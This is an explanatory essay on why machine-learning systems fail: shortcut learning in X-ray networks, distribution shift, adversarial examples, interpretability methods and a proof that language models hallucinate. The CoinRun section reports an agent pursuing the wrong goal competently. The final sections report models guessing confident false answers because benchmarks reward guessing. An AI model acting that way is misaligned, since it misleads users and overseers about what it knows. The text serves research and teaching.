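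The two training sources had very different rates of pneumonia, 34.2 percent at Mount Sinai and 1.2 percent at the NIH. As a result, Mount Sinai supplied 91 percent of the X-rays with pneumonia, while the NIH supplied 80 percent of those without it. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking for pneumonia, would have given an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each source separately, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its AUC at Indiana was no lower than these. The combined test had therefore overstated the network's ability to read X-rays, which does not seem to have declined at the new hospital.

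The researchers trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It correctly identified 99.95 percent of the NIH X-rays and 99.98 percent of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital without it. Differences in equipment or image compression may have left traces throughout the image.

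This showed that information about the hospital was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. Zech and colleagues therefore assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. In every set, 5 percent of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of these cases from each source varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
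|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more closely the hospital was linked to the diagnosis, the better the networks did on the held-out test and the worse they did on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks were using the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

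Training at a single hospital would not have removed the problem. A network could also tell whether a Mount Sinai X-ray from a portable scanner came from a ward or the emergency department, with no mistakes on more than 6,000 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent) than in the emergency department (32.8 percent). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only after looking through the images by hand.

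### The game agent that ran past the coin

A rule that chooses actions can fail in the same way. In the computer game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning. The network received a reward only for collecting the coin, which was always at the right end of the level.

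The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Running right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, and running right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which an agent does nothing sensible under new conditions. They suggest that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, because a competent agent can do more damage than an incompetent one.

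An agent can often achieve the intended goal without pursuing it. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of levels, and a baseline agent did so in 55.50 percent. The trained agent therefore probably collected most of its coins by accident, because they happened to lie in its path. Its small advantage over the baseline may have come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

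In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then put it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Nothing in its training made this a mistake, since every line had been yellow and there had been no gems. The task's designers may have meant the shape, but the agent's inductive bias favoured the colour.

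### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system meets in use and those it was trained on. Let x be an input, y its correct label, and P(x, y) the probability of meeting the two together. There are two ways to split this probability:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given the label. Statisticians classify shifts by which of these parts changes.

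In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but P(y | x) stays the same. A new retinal camera is roughly an example, because it changes the pictures but not whether the patient's eye is diseased. A rule that gave the right probabilities for every possible picture would be unaffected. But training checks a rule only on the sort of pictures in the training data, which is why two models could agree on four cameras and disagree on a fifth. People can also create unusual inputs on purpose, such as adversarial examples, which are altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong.

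In a label shift, the label frequencies P(y) change but P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose that pneumonia looks the same everywhere, and that a system detects 80 percent of cases and raises a false alarm for 20 percent of healthy patients. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2 percent, about 68 percent of its alarms would be correct. At the NIH's rate of 1.2 percent, only about 5 percent would be. This is the easiest shift to correct if the new frequency is known. Let p be the old rate of the disease and q the new one. The odds of disease for each patient then change by a fixed factor:

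new odds = old odds × [q / (1 − q)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

An X-ray that indicates a 50 percent chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai would indicate only about a 2.3 percent chance at the NIH.

In a concept shift, the relation P(y | x) changes. Following the asthma rule would have caused one. Once the hospital stopped sending patients with asthma to intensive care, those with the same records as earlier patients would have been more likely to die. More records from the earlier period would not have helped, since they all described outcomes under the old policy.

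Real shifts often combine several of these changes. The Mount Sinai patients were older on average than those at the NIH, so P(x) differed, and so did the pneumonia rate, P(y). Zech and colleagues also labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays more liberally, counting one as positive even if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The same X-ray could therefore get different labels at the two sites, so P(y | x) differed too.

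### The re-made ImageNet test

A shift is hard to avoid even when researchers try. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to the same website at about the same time as the originals, and hired online workers to check them under the original instructions. They then tested a wide range of existing models on the new test sets.

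Every model did worse, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the model with the best original score dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and AlexNet, a much older model, dropped from 56.5 to 44.0 percent.

Recht and colleagues split the increase in error into three parts:

new test error − old test error = (true error on the old distribution − old test error) + (true error on the new distribution − true error on the old distribution) + (new test error − true error on the new distribution)

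The last bracket is the effect of chance in drawing the new pictures. With 10,000 pictures, it should be about one percentage point at most, far too little to explain the loss in accuracy. The bracket after the equals sign measures how far researchers had tuned their models to the old test pictures, which they had been using for almost ten years. Newer models tended to lose slightly less accuracy than older ones, but they should have lost more if tuning were the cause, because more tuning had gone into them. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

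This leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the two distributions. Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest pictures they had collected, they could almost exactly reproduce the old scores. Their explanation rests partly on ruling out the others, and nobody has defined either distribution precisely enough to check it. In any case, the old test ranked the models well but was a poor guide to how many mistakes they would make on new photographs chosen in nearly the same way.

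### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters.

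In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents and earlier studies with Epic's involvement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's alert level, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67 percent), although it raised alerts for 18 percent of patients. Only 12 percent of its alerts were correct, and it identified just 7 percent of the sepsis patients whom doctors had missed.

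(The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, or NHLBI, which supported the research, misread the main figure. NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought* describes the model as "63% effective at detecting sepsis early". An AUC of 0.63 is not a detection rate, and the model detected 33 percent of cases.)

Part of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers grants that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, whereas the Michigan team used clinical criteria. The two definitions can give the same patient record different labels or onset times, so a model may do well on one and badly on the other.

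The model may also have relied on a shortcut. It used antibiotics as one of its inputs, and a later study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), lists this among the possible reasons for its poor results. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. A model can predict sepsis quite well from those orders, but its alerts then come too late to give doctors new information. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations of the model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

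### Whether larger models and broader data help

Larger models trained on more data do much better on unfamiliar pictures. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, BiT classified 55.5 percent of pixelated pictures correctly, compared with 19.7 percent for ResNet-50, and its accuracy on ObjectNet was twice as high. Two versions of BiT also disagreed on only 25 percent of the ObjectNet pictures, half as many as two ResNet-50 networks. But the seed still made a difference. On pictures with altered contrast, accuracy varied more among the BiT versions than among the ResNet-50 networks, even though all the BiT versions had started from the same pre-trained network. The models tested date from 2020 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about the much larger models in use today.

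Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that larger datasets alone would not eliminate shortcuts. Many shortcuts reflect real regularities, and a dataset with a thousand times as many photographs of cows would still show most cows on grass. The CoinRun experiments support this. The agent in the 2023 replication trained on 100,000 different levels and still learned to run to the right, because the coin was in the same place in all of them.

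A small amount of the right variety helped far more. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained on levels where the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth coped with coins anywhere in the level. But the researchers had to know that the coin's position mattered. Nobody had thought of varying the scanners in the Mount Sinai X-rays, because nobody had noticed that they differed.

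Adding a new source of data can create a shortcut. A network trained only on NIH X-rays cannot use the difference between the NIH and Mount Sinai to predict pneumonia. When Zech and colleagues combined X-rays from both hospitals, that difference became one of the most useful clues in the data. In the set where both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the difference did not help predict it, and the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on its held-out test.

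Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model used the same fixed weights at every hospital. Epic adapted version 2, released in 2022, to each hospital. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, version 2 trains on local data and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Version 2 did better at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1.

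The study does not show how much of the improvement came from the local data, because Epic also changed the learning algorithm and the definition of sepsis at the same time. The study excluded 10 to 30 percent of the sepsis patients at each site because they met the criteria within an hour and before a blood count was available. When the researchers set the alert level to detect 60 percent of the remaining cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients flagged by version 2 had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for version 1.

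The score needed to reach that detection rate, on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's alert level could therefore miss many more cases or raise many more false alarms than it expected. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients. They report that more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

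## Errors that are hard to explain even afterwards

Zech and colleagues could explain their X-ray networks' errors because they suspected the networks were using the hospital as a clue and trained new networks to test the idea. An engineer who has only a large network and a wrong answer has much less information. Unlike in the Cloudflare failure, there is no faulty line of code to find, and a single answer usually depends on a very large number of weights, the numbers adjusted during training.

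Correcting one error can also make right answers wrong. Suppose an engineer has the rule f(x) = x from the puzzle about f(0), then learns that f(0) should be 9. Adding 9 to the rule gives the right answer at 0 but wrong answers on all three training examples. Switching to the cubic rule keeps the training examples right but changes the answers at the other fifteen inputs, some of which may have been correct. A programmer would add a line of code that applies only when x is 0. Engineers can put a line like that in front of a neural network, but it covers only the inputs they have thought of. Retraining the network on the missed case adjusts weights that also affect its answers to other inputs.

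### Adversarial examples and the linear explanation

Researchers have studied one kind of puzzling error, the adversarial example, more closely than any other. If a model f classifies an input x correctly, an adversarial example is an altered input x + η for which

f(x + η) ≠ f(x), although |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

For a picture, ηᵢ is the change in one pixel value, and ε is the limit on the size of that change, usually so low that people cannot see the difference. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixel values of a photograph by about the smallest amount that an ordinary image file can record, and GoogLeNet classified it differently.

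Earlier researchers had suspected that neural networks were too irregular, or that they had overfitted. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. A linear rule multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, so an alteration changes the total by

w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ.

If every change has size ε and pushes the total in the same direction, the total moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so with ε = 0.007 the total moves by about 1,054 × m. That is as much as if about a thousand of the inputs had gone from one end of a 0-to-1 scale to the other. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if the weights are all about equally large, they typically move the total by only about 2.7 × m. This would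 explain why a network can cope with random noise and still fail on a much fainter alteration.

Simple linear classifiers do have this weakness. One that read handwritten digits got 99.9 percent of altered digits wrong, although people could still read them. The limit on changes to each pixel was much looser here, at a quarter of the scale from white to black. Neural networks are more complicated, but their designers keep them nearly linear because that makes them easier to train.

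*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this argument. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of possible inputs, and switch to a different linear function at the borders. If the linear explanation were strictly true, a picture and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. In the paper's experiments they lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more borders than a path in a random direction. This refutes the strict version, but a looser one may still hold, because small effects can add up across many pixels even in a network that is only roughly linear.

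### The relabelled photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations exploit patterns that really do help to classify pictures. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, not only features people recognise, such as a tail or a pair of ears. Some predictive patterns may be so faint that people do not notice them and a tiny alteration can reverse them. The paper calls these non-robust features.

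To test the idea, they picked a new category for each training photograph, altered the photograph slightly so that an ordinary trained network put it in that category, and changed its label to match. A photograph that still looked exactly like a dog might now have the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

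They made two versions of the relabelled set. In one, they chose each new category at random. In the other, the old category determined the new one, so that every dog might be relabelled "cat" and every cat "ship". The table gives the percentage of ordinary test photographs that the new networks classified correctly. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's categories into a few broad ones.

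| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered photographs, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10 percent. If the alterations had exploited only accidental quirks of the first network, they would have contained no information about real cats for the new network to learn. The last row is the most convincing, because a network that learned from the visible shapes in that set would have labelled every real dog a cat and scored close to zero. The new network scored 43.7 percent, so it must have learned from the alterations, and the patterns it learned must also occur in unaltered photographs.

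This may also explain why an image that fools one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar pictures can pick up the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the version with fixed labels. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by pictures altered to fool the original network.

Other researchers soon raised objections. Gabriel Goh pointed out that altering a picture towards "cat" might add a trace of visible cat-like features. He measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy in the version with random labels. Leakage is a less plausible explanation for the other version, where the visible features point strongly to the wrong category. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify real pictures. Ilyas and colleagues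 accept that adversarial examples may also have other causes. Their experiment therefore shows that some of these errors come from real patterns in the data, but not that all of them do.

People may also be better at seeing the patterns than the theory suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would give them. Their guesses were well above chance for most of the images. The dispute has continued, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the errors to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so features have to share units.

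### Training networks to resist alterations

Engineers can reduce these errors without settling what causes them by training on correctly labeled altered pictures. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, the error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. The error rate on unaltered digits also fell slightly.

On photographs, this kind of training prevents some errors on altered pictures but usually introduces others on unaltered ones. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models, meaning those trained to resist alterations, with ordinary ones. It measures resistance with AutoAttack, a set of automated attacks that *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes as widely considered the most reliable test. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 on each change, the robust models classified 27 to 64 percent of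 pictures correctly under attack. They classified 82 to 94 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, and none did better than an ordinary network of the same design. Where the designs matched directly, the robust models' accuracy on unaltered pictures was 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower.

The results on ImageNet are similar, even when the limit on alterations is halved. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes a robust network from 2024 that classified 79.1 percent of a sample of unaltered photographs correctly. Under AutoAttack, it classified 53.1 percent correctly, about a third fewer. As the paper's title indicates, a network that resists small alterations does not necessarily categorize pictures the way people do.

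### Attribution maps

If a network relies partly on patterns that people cannot recognise, an explanation limited to recognisable ones is incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that explanations of such a network cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. This is a problem for attribution maps, also called saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to the answer. The simplest kind shows, for each pixel, how much a slight change would raise or lower the score for a category.

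People tend to judge such maps by whether they look sensible, for example by whether they highlight the bird in a picture labelled "bird". But a map that looks sensible may explain nothing, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until it had lost everything it had learned. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, still produced almost the same maps.

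For a second check, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. On new pictures, this network did no better than chance. A Guided Backpropagation map of a handwritten zero still highlighted most of the digit. Some of the maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without any training. Someone who sees the outline of the bird in such a map can easily mistake it for the basis of the network's answer.

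Simple gradient maps and GradCAM passed both checks. Some other methods were harder to judge. After the researchers randomised several layers, these methods' maps still showed the bird, but they differed from the originals in which pixels they marked as counting for or against the answer.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that some of the failures may result from the tasks that Adebayo and colleagues chose. For example, a map of a handwritten digit on a blank background has little to highlight except the digit. Their criticism weakens the case against particular methods, but it isn't evidence that the maps are right. Even an accurate map shows only where a clue is. It could have drawn attention to the metal token in the corner of an X-ray, but it would be of little help if the hospital's equipment left traces all over the image, because it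 would highlight everything.

### Influence functions

Instead of looking for the cause in the input, engineers can look for it in the training data. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how a model would change if they left out one training example and trained it again. For a model with n training examples, the estimate is

change in the weights ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × g.

Here g describes how the loss on the omitted example changes with each weight, and H describes how sharply the average loss curves around its lowest point. Suppose a model predicts £200,000 for every house, the average of 100 sales, and one of those houses sold for £1 million. With squared loss, the formula estimates that leaving that sale out would lower the prediction by £800,000/100 = £8,000. The true figure is £800,000/99, or about £8,081. An engineer can repeat the calculation for every example, rank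 the sales by their effect on a prediction, and check the top of the list for mistakes.

For a network with a billion weights, H is a table with a billion rows and a billion columns, so engineers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a lowest point and that retraining would end up close by. Neither is safe to assume for a large network, since D'Amour and colleagues found that changing only the random seed can change many of its answers.

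A ranked list is most useful when a few bad examples caused the error. The asthma rule instead came from many accurate records, each of which probably had little influence by itself.

### Tracing the steps inside a language model

A third approach is to follow the computation itself. This is difficult partly because a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by training a second network to imitate parts of it. The second network uses 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, and only a few are active at a time. For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer, a method they call circuit tracing.

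Such a graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers strengthened or weakened features in the original. When Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph showed features for Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

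The researchers used the same method to study hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements produced by a language model. When they asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could not find a record of him, as the name was unfamiliar to it. The graph suggested that features meaning "can't answer" are active by default in any chat, and that features for familiar names suppress them. For Michael Jordan, the familiar-name features suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

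This mechanism can fail. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. Some of the features for familiar names and known answers were weakly active, apparently because the model had learned his name without learning which papers he wrote. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the model eventually declined to answer.

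Contrary to expectation, activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. The researchers also had to change features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, so the circuit they found is probably only part of the mechanism. They report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, and even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

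Researchers have since developed tools for narrower questions. Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, combine several existing techniques to produce a causal map of how a false statement arises. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how to tell from a model's internal activity whether an answer came from the user's prompt or from what the model learned in training. An engineer whose system gives a wrong answer despite being given the right document could use such a method to check whether the model answered from its training instead.

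### Predicting which other inputs will fail

An engineer who has explained one false citation still needs to know which other questions will produce one. If the familiar-name explanation is right, the risk should be highest for people whose names are well known but whose work the model has barely learned. To test this, someone would have to pick such names in advance and count the false answers.

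An explanation, like a learned rule, can fit every case examined so far and still be wrong about the next. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A researcher finds a unit that is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word. The unit might detect doctors, which would mean the model is biased, or men, which would mean the model is only applying grammar. Sentences like those in the training data cannot distinguish the two possibilities. The paper also cites a real case in which researchers used chat transcripts to identify a feature linked to refusals, but the feature failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues want explanations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and find that none of four common families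 of methods yet meets all three standards.

Some explanations have passed a test of this kind. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used known mechanisms to predict which answers would be wrong. In one task, a language model has to determine whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier work had found where the model represents how the price compares with the limits. Huang and colleagues made irrelevant changes to the questions, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, which made the model less accurate. For each changed question, they copied the model's internal values for the comparison into the model as it processed familiar questions. If the model then reliably gave the same answer as it had to the changed question, Huang and colleagues predicted that this answer was correct.

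Across five tasks, this method improved the average AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones by 13.84 percent compared with earlier methods. The advantage appeared under changed conditions, while on familiar questions the model's own confidence predicted correctness about as well. Researchers must also work out at least part of the mechanism before they can use the method, and they have done so for few of the tasks people give to language models.

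Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, compare predicting a model's behavior on new data to specifying the tolerances of an engineering instrument, the conditions under which it may fail. They trained 270 small models to accept or reject strings of brackets. In training, every acceptable string was properly nested, like (()), and every unacceptable one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could learn either to check the nesting or just to count. All the models judged at least 99 percent of held-out strings correctly, but they disagreed about strings such as )(, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order.

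The researchers looked at attention heads, the parts of a model that select which positions in a string to draw information from. In some models, certain heads singled out places where too many brackets had closed, even on ordinary strings. These models were more likely to reject badly nested strings. Yet when the researchers disabled the models' attention patterns, models with the most common type of these heads got better at rejecting such strings. That type of head indicated that a model had learned the nesting rule, but it interfered with the model's use of the rule.

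Disabling the attention patterns also lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, although it had large effects on unfamiliar ones. An engineer who tested an explanation only on familiar inputs could therefore conclude that a component hardly matters when it determines the model's answers on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues point to one success in a real language model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model performs a counting task and uses its attention patterns to propose a specific way to make it fail. For the bracket models, Li and colleagues had hundreds of copies to compare and knew in advance which two rules fitted the training data, whereas an engineer usually has one large model and no list of the rules it might have learned.

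## Errors of language models

Language models learn from examples too, but their examples are ordinary text, with no labels marking sentences as true or false. The first stage of training, pretraining, uses a very large body of text to adjust the model's weights so that it predicts each next word from the words before it. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. In the second stage, post-training, developers use sample answers and reinforcement learning to turn the base model into an assistant.

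In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. Some false statements come from errors in the training text, but Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would produce false statements even if everything in its training text were true.

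### Writing true statements and recognising them

The argument compares writing a valid, plausible statement with judging whether a given plausible statement is valid. A valid statement is either true or an admission such as "I don't know". Any base model can be used to judge validity, and if many of its judgments are wrong, it must also write many false statements.

Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible but false ones. The judge accepts a statement if the base model gives it a probability above 1/E, and rejects it otherwise. Half of the judge's test cases are valid statements, sampled in proportion to their frequency in the training text, and half are false statements, all equally likely.

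The judge sometimes accepts false statements, but only those that the model writes with probability above 1/E. Each false statement appears in the test with probability 1/(2E), so the ones the judge accepts are at least twice as common in the model's writing as in the test.

The judge may also reject a valid statement because the model gives it a probability of 1/E or less. If such statements make up 20 percent of the training text, they make up 10 percent of the test. A model that is calibrated in the sense needed here writes statements below the threshold about as often as they occur in the training text, so they make up about 20 percent of its output. Hardly any of these can be valid, because there are only V valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/E, so together they account for at most V/E of the output. The rest of the 20 percent is false, so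 the share of false statements in the output is again about twice the share of mistakes in the test.

Adding the two cases together gives

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the judge) − V/E − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training text.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model wrote statements above the threshold too often, lowering all their probabilities by the same small factor, and raising the others to compensate, would reduce the pretraining loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the loss changes under this adjustment at a rate of exactly δ, so δ is near zero once training has reached a low point in the loss. They also reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Reinforcement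 learning can pull a model away from calibration, because it trains the model for goals other than predicting text.

### Facts that appear only once in the training text

The bound matters only where validity is hard to judge, as with birthdays, which follow no pattern. As in the puzzle about f(0), the training text gives no reason to prefer any of the 365 dates for a person whose birthday it omits. Kalai and colleagues use the same idea in their proof. Training cannot depend on the omitted birthdays, so we can imagine drawing them at random after training. On average, any judge is then wrong about them half the time.

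We can estimate how often a question will concern someone whose birthday is missing from the training text with a method that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. Suppose the text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20 percent chance that the person's birthday appears nowhere else. A new statement from the same source is in the same position as the one we removed, so the chance that it concerns someone missing from the training text is also about 20 percent.

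The resulting floor, which holds with a probability of at least 99 percent, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

N is the number of training statements, s is the share of them about a fact seen exactly once, and E is now the number of possible wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. In the example, the second term is about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated base model gets at least 18 percent of birthdays wrong. With only a million statements, the third term would be nearly 12 points, and the lower bound would fall below 8 percent.

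Facts seen once matter in the theorem only because their number indicates how many facts are missing from the training text. The theorem doesn't imply that models get those facts wrong, as people sometimes think. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that memorises every birthday in the text, including those that appear once, and picks a random date for everybody else. In the example, its error rate is at most about 20.1 percent, close to the floor, and all its errors concern people whose birthdays are not in the text.

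The theorem assumes that every training statement is true, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. The theorem also assumes that the facts are random and independent of one another, but a model can make fewer errors when this assumption fails. For example, first names go in and out of fashion, so a person's decade of birth is easier to guess than the day.

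*Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of the theorem, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, a "fact" is whatever the source of the training documents can produce, true or not. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. In the 2025 version, the user of the theorem decides which statements count as errors.

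A judge can also fail because the model is badly suited to the question. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model cannot tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" is too far back. If the two are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Letter counting is a newer example. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. Models process text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and found one D. More training text would probably not have been the obvious remedy in either case.

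### How abstention avoids the floor

The floor applies only to calibrated models, and an uncalibrated model can easily avoid it. Kalai and colleagues suggest a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a list, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. In the birthday example, a model that gave the birthdays it had seen and abstained on the remaining 20 percent would make no errors. The training text contains a date in those cases, so the model's δ would be 20 percentage points, which cancels the floor exactly. Pretraining works against such a model because it rewards "I don't know" only as often as the phrase occurs in the text.

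Post-training can teach a model to abstain. Researchers who traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku found that "can't answer" was the default for unfamiliar names, which suggests that post-training partly succeeds. Yet assistants still guess, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, even a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero. Of ten widely used tests they looked at, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers who choose between models by such scores will tend to choose the ones that guess. This explanation is plausible, but the survey of tests doesn't measure how much of the guessing the scoring causes.

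Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

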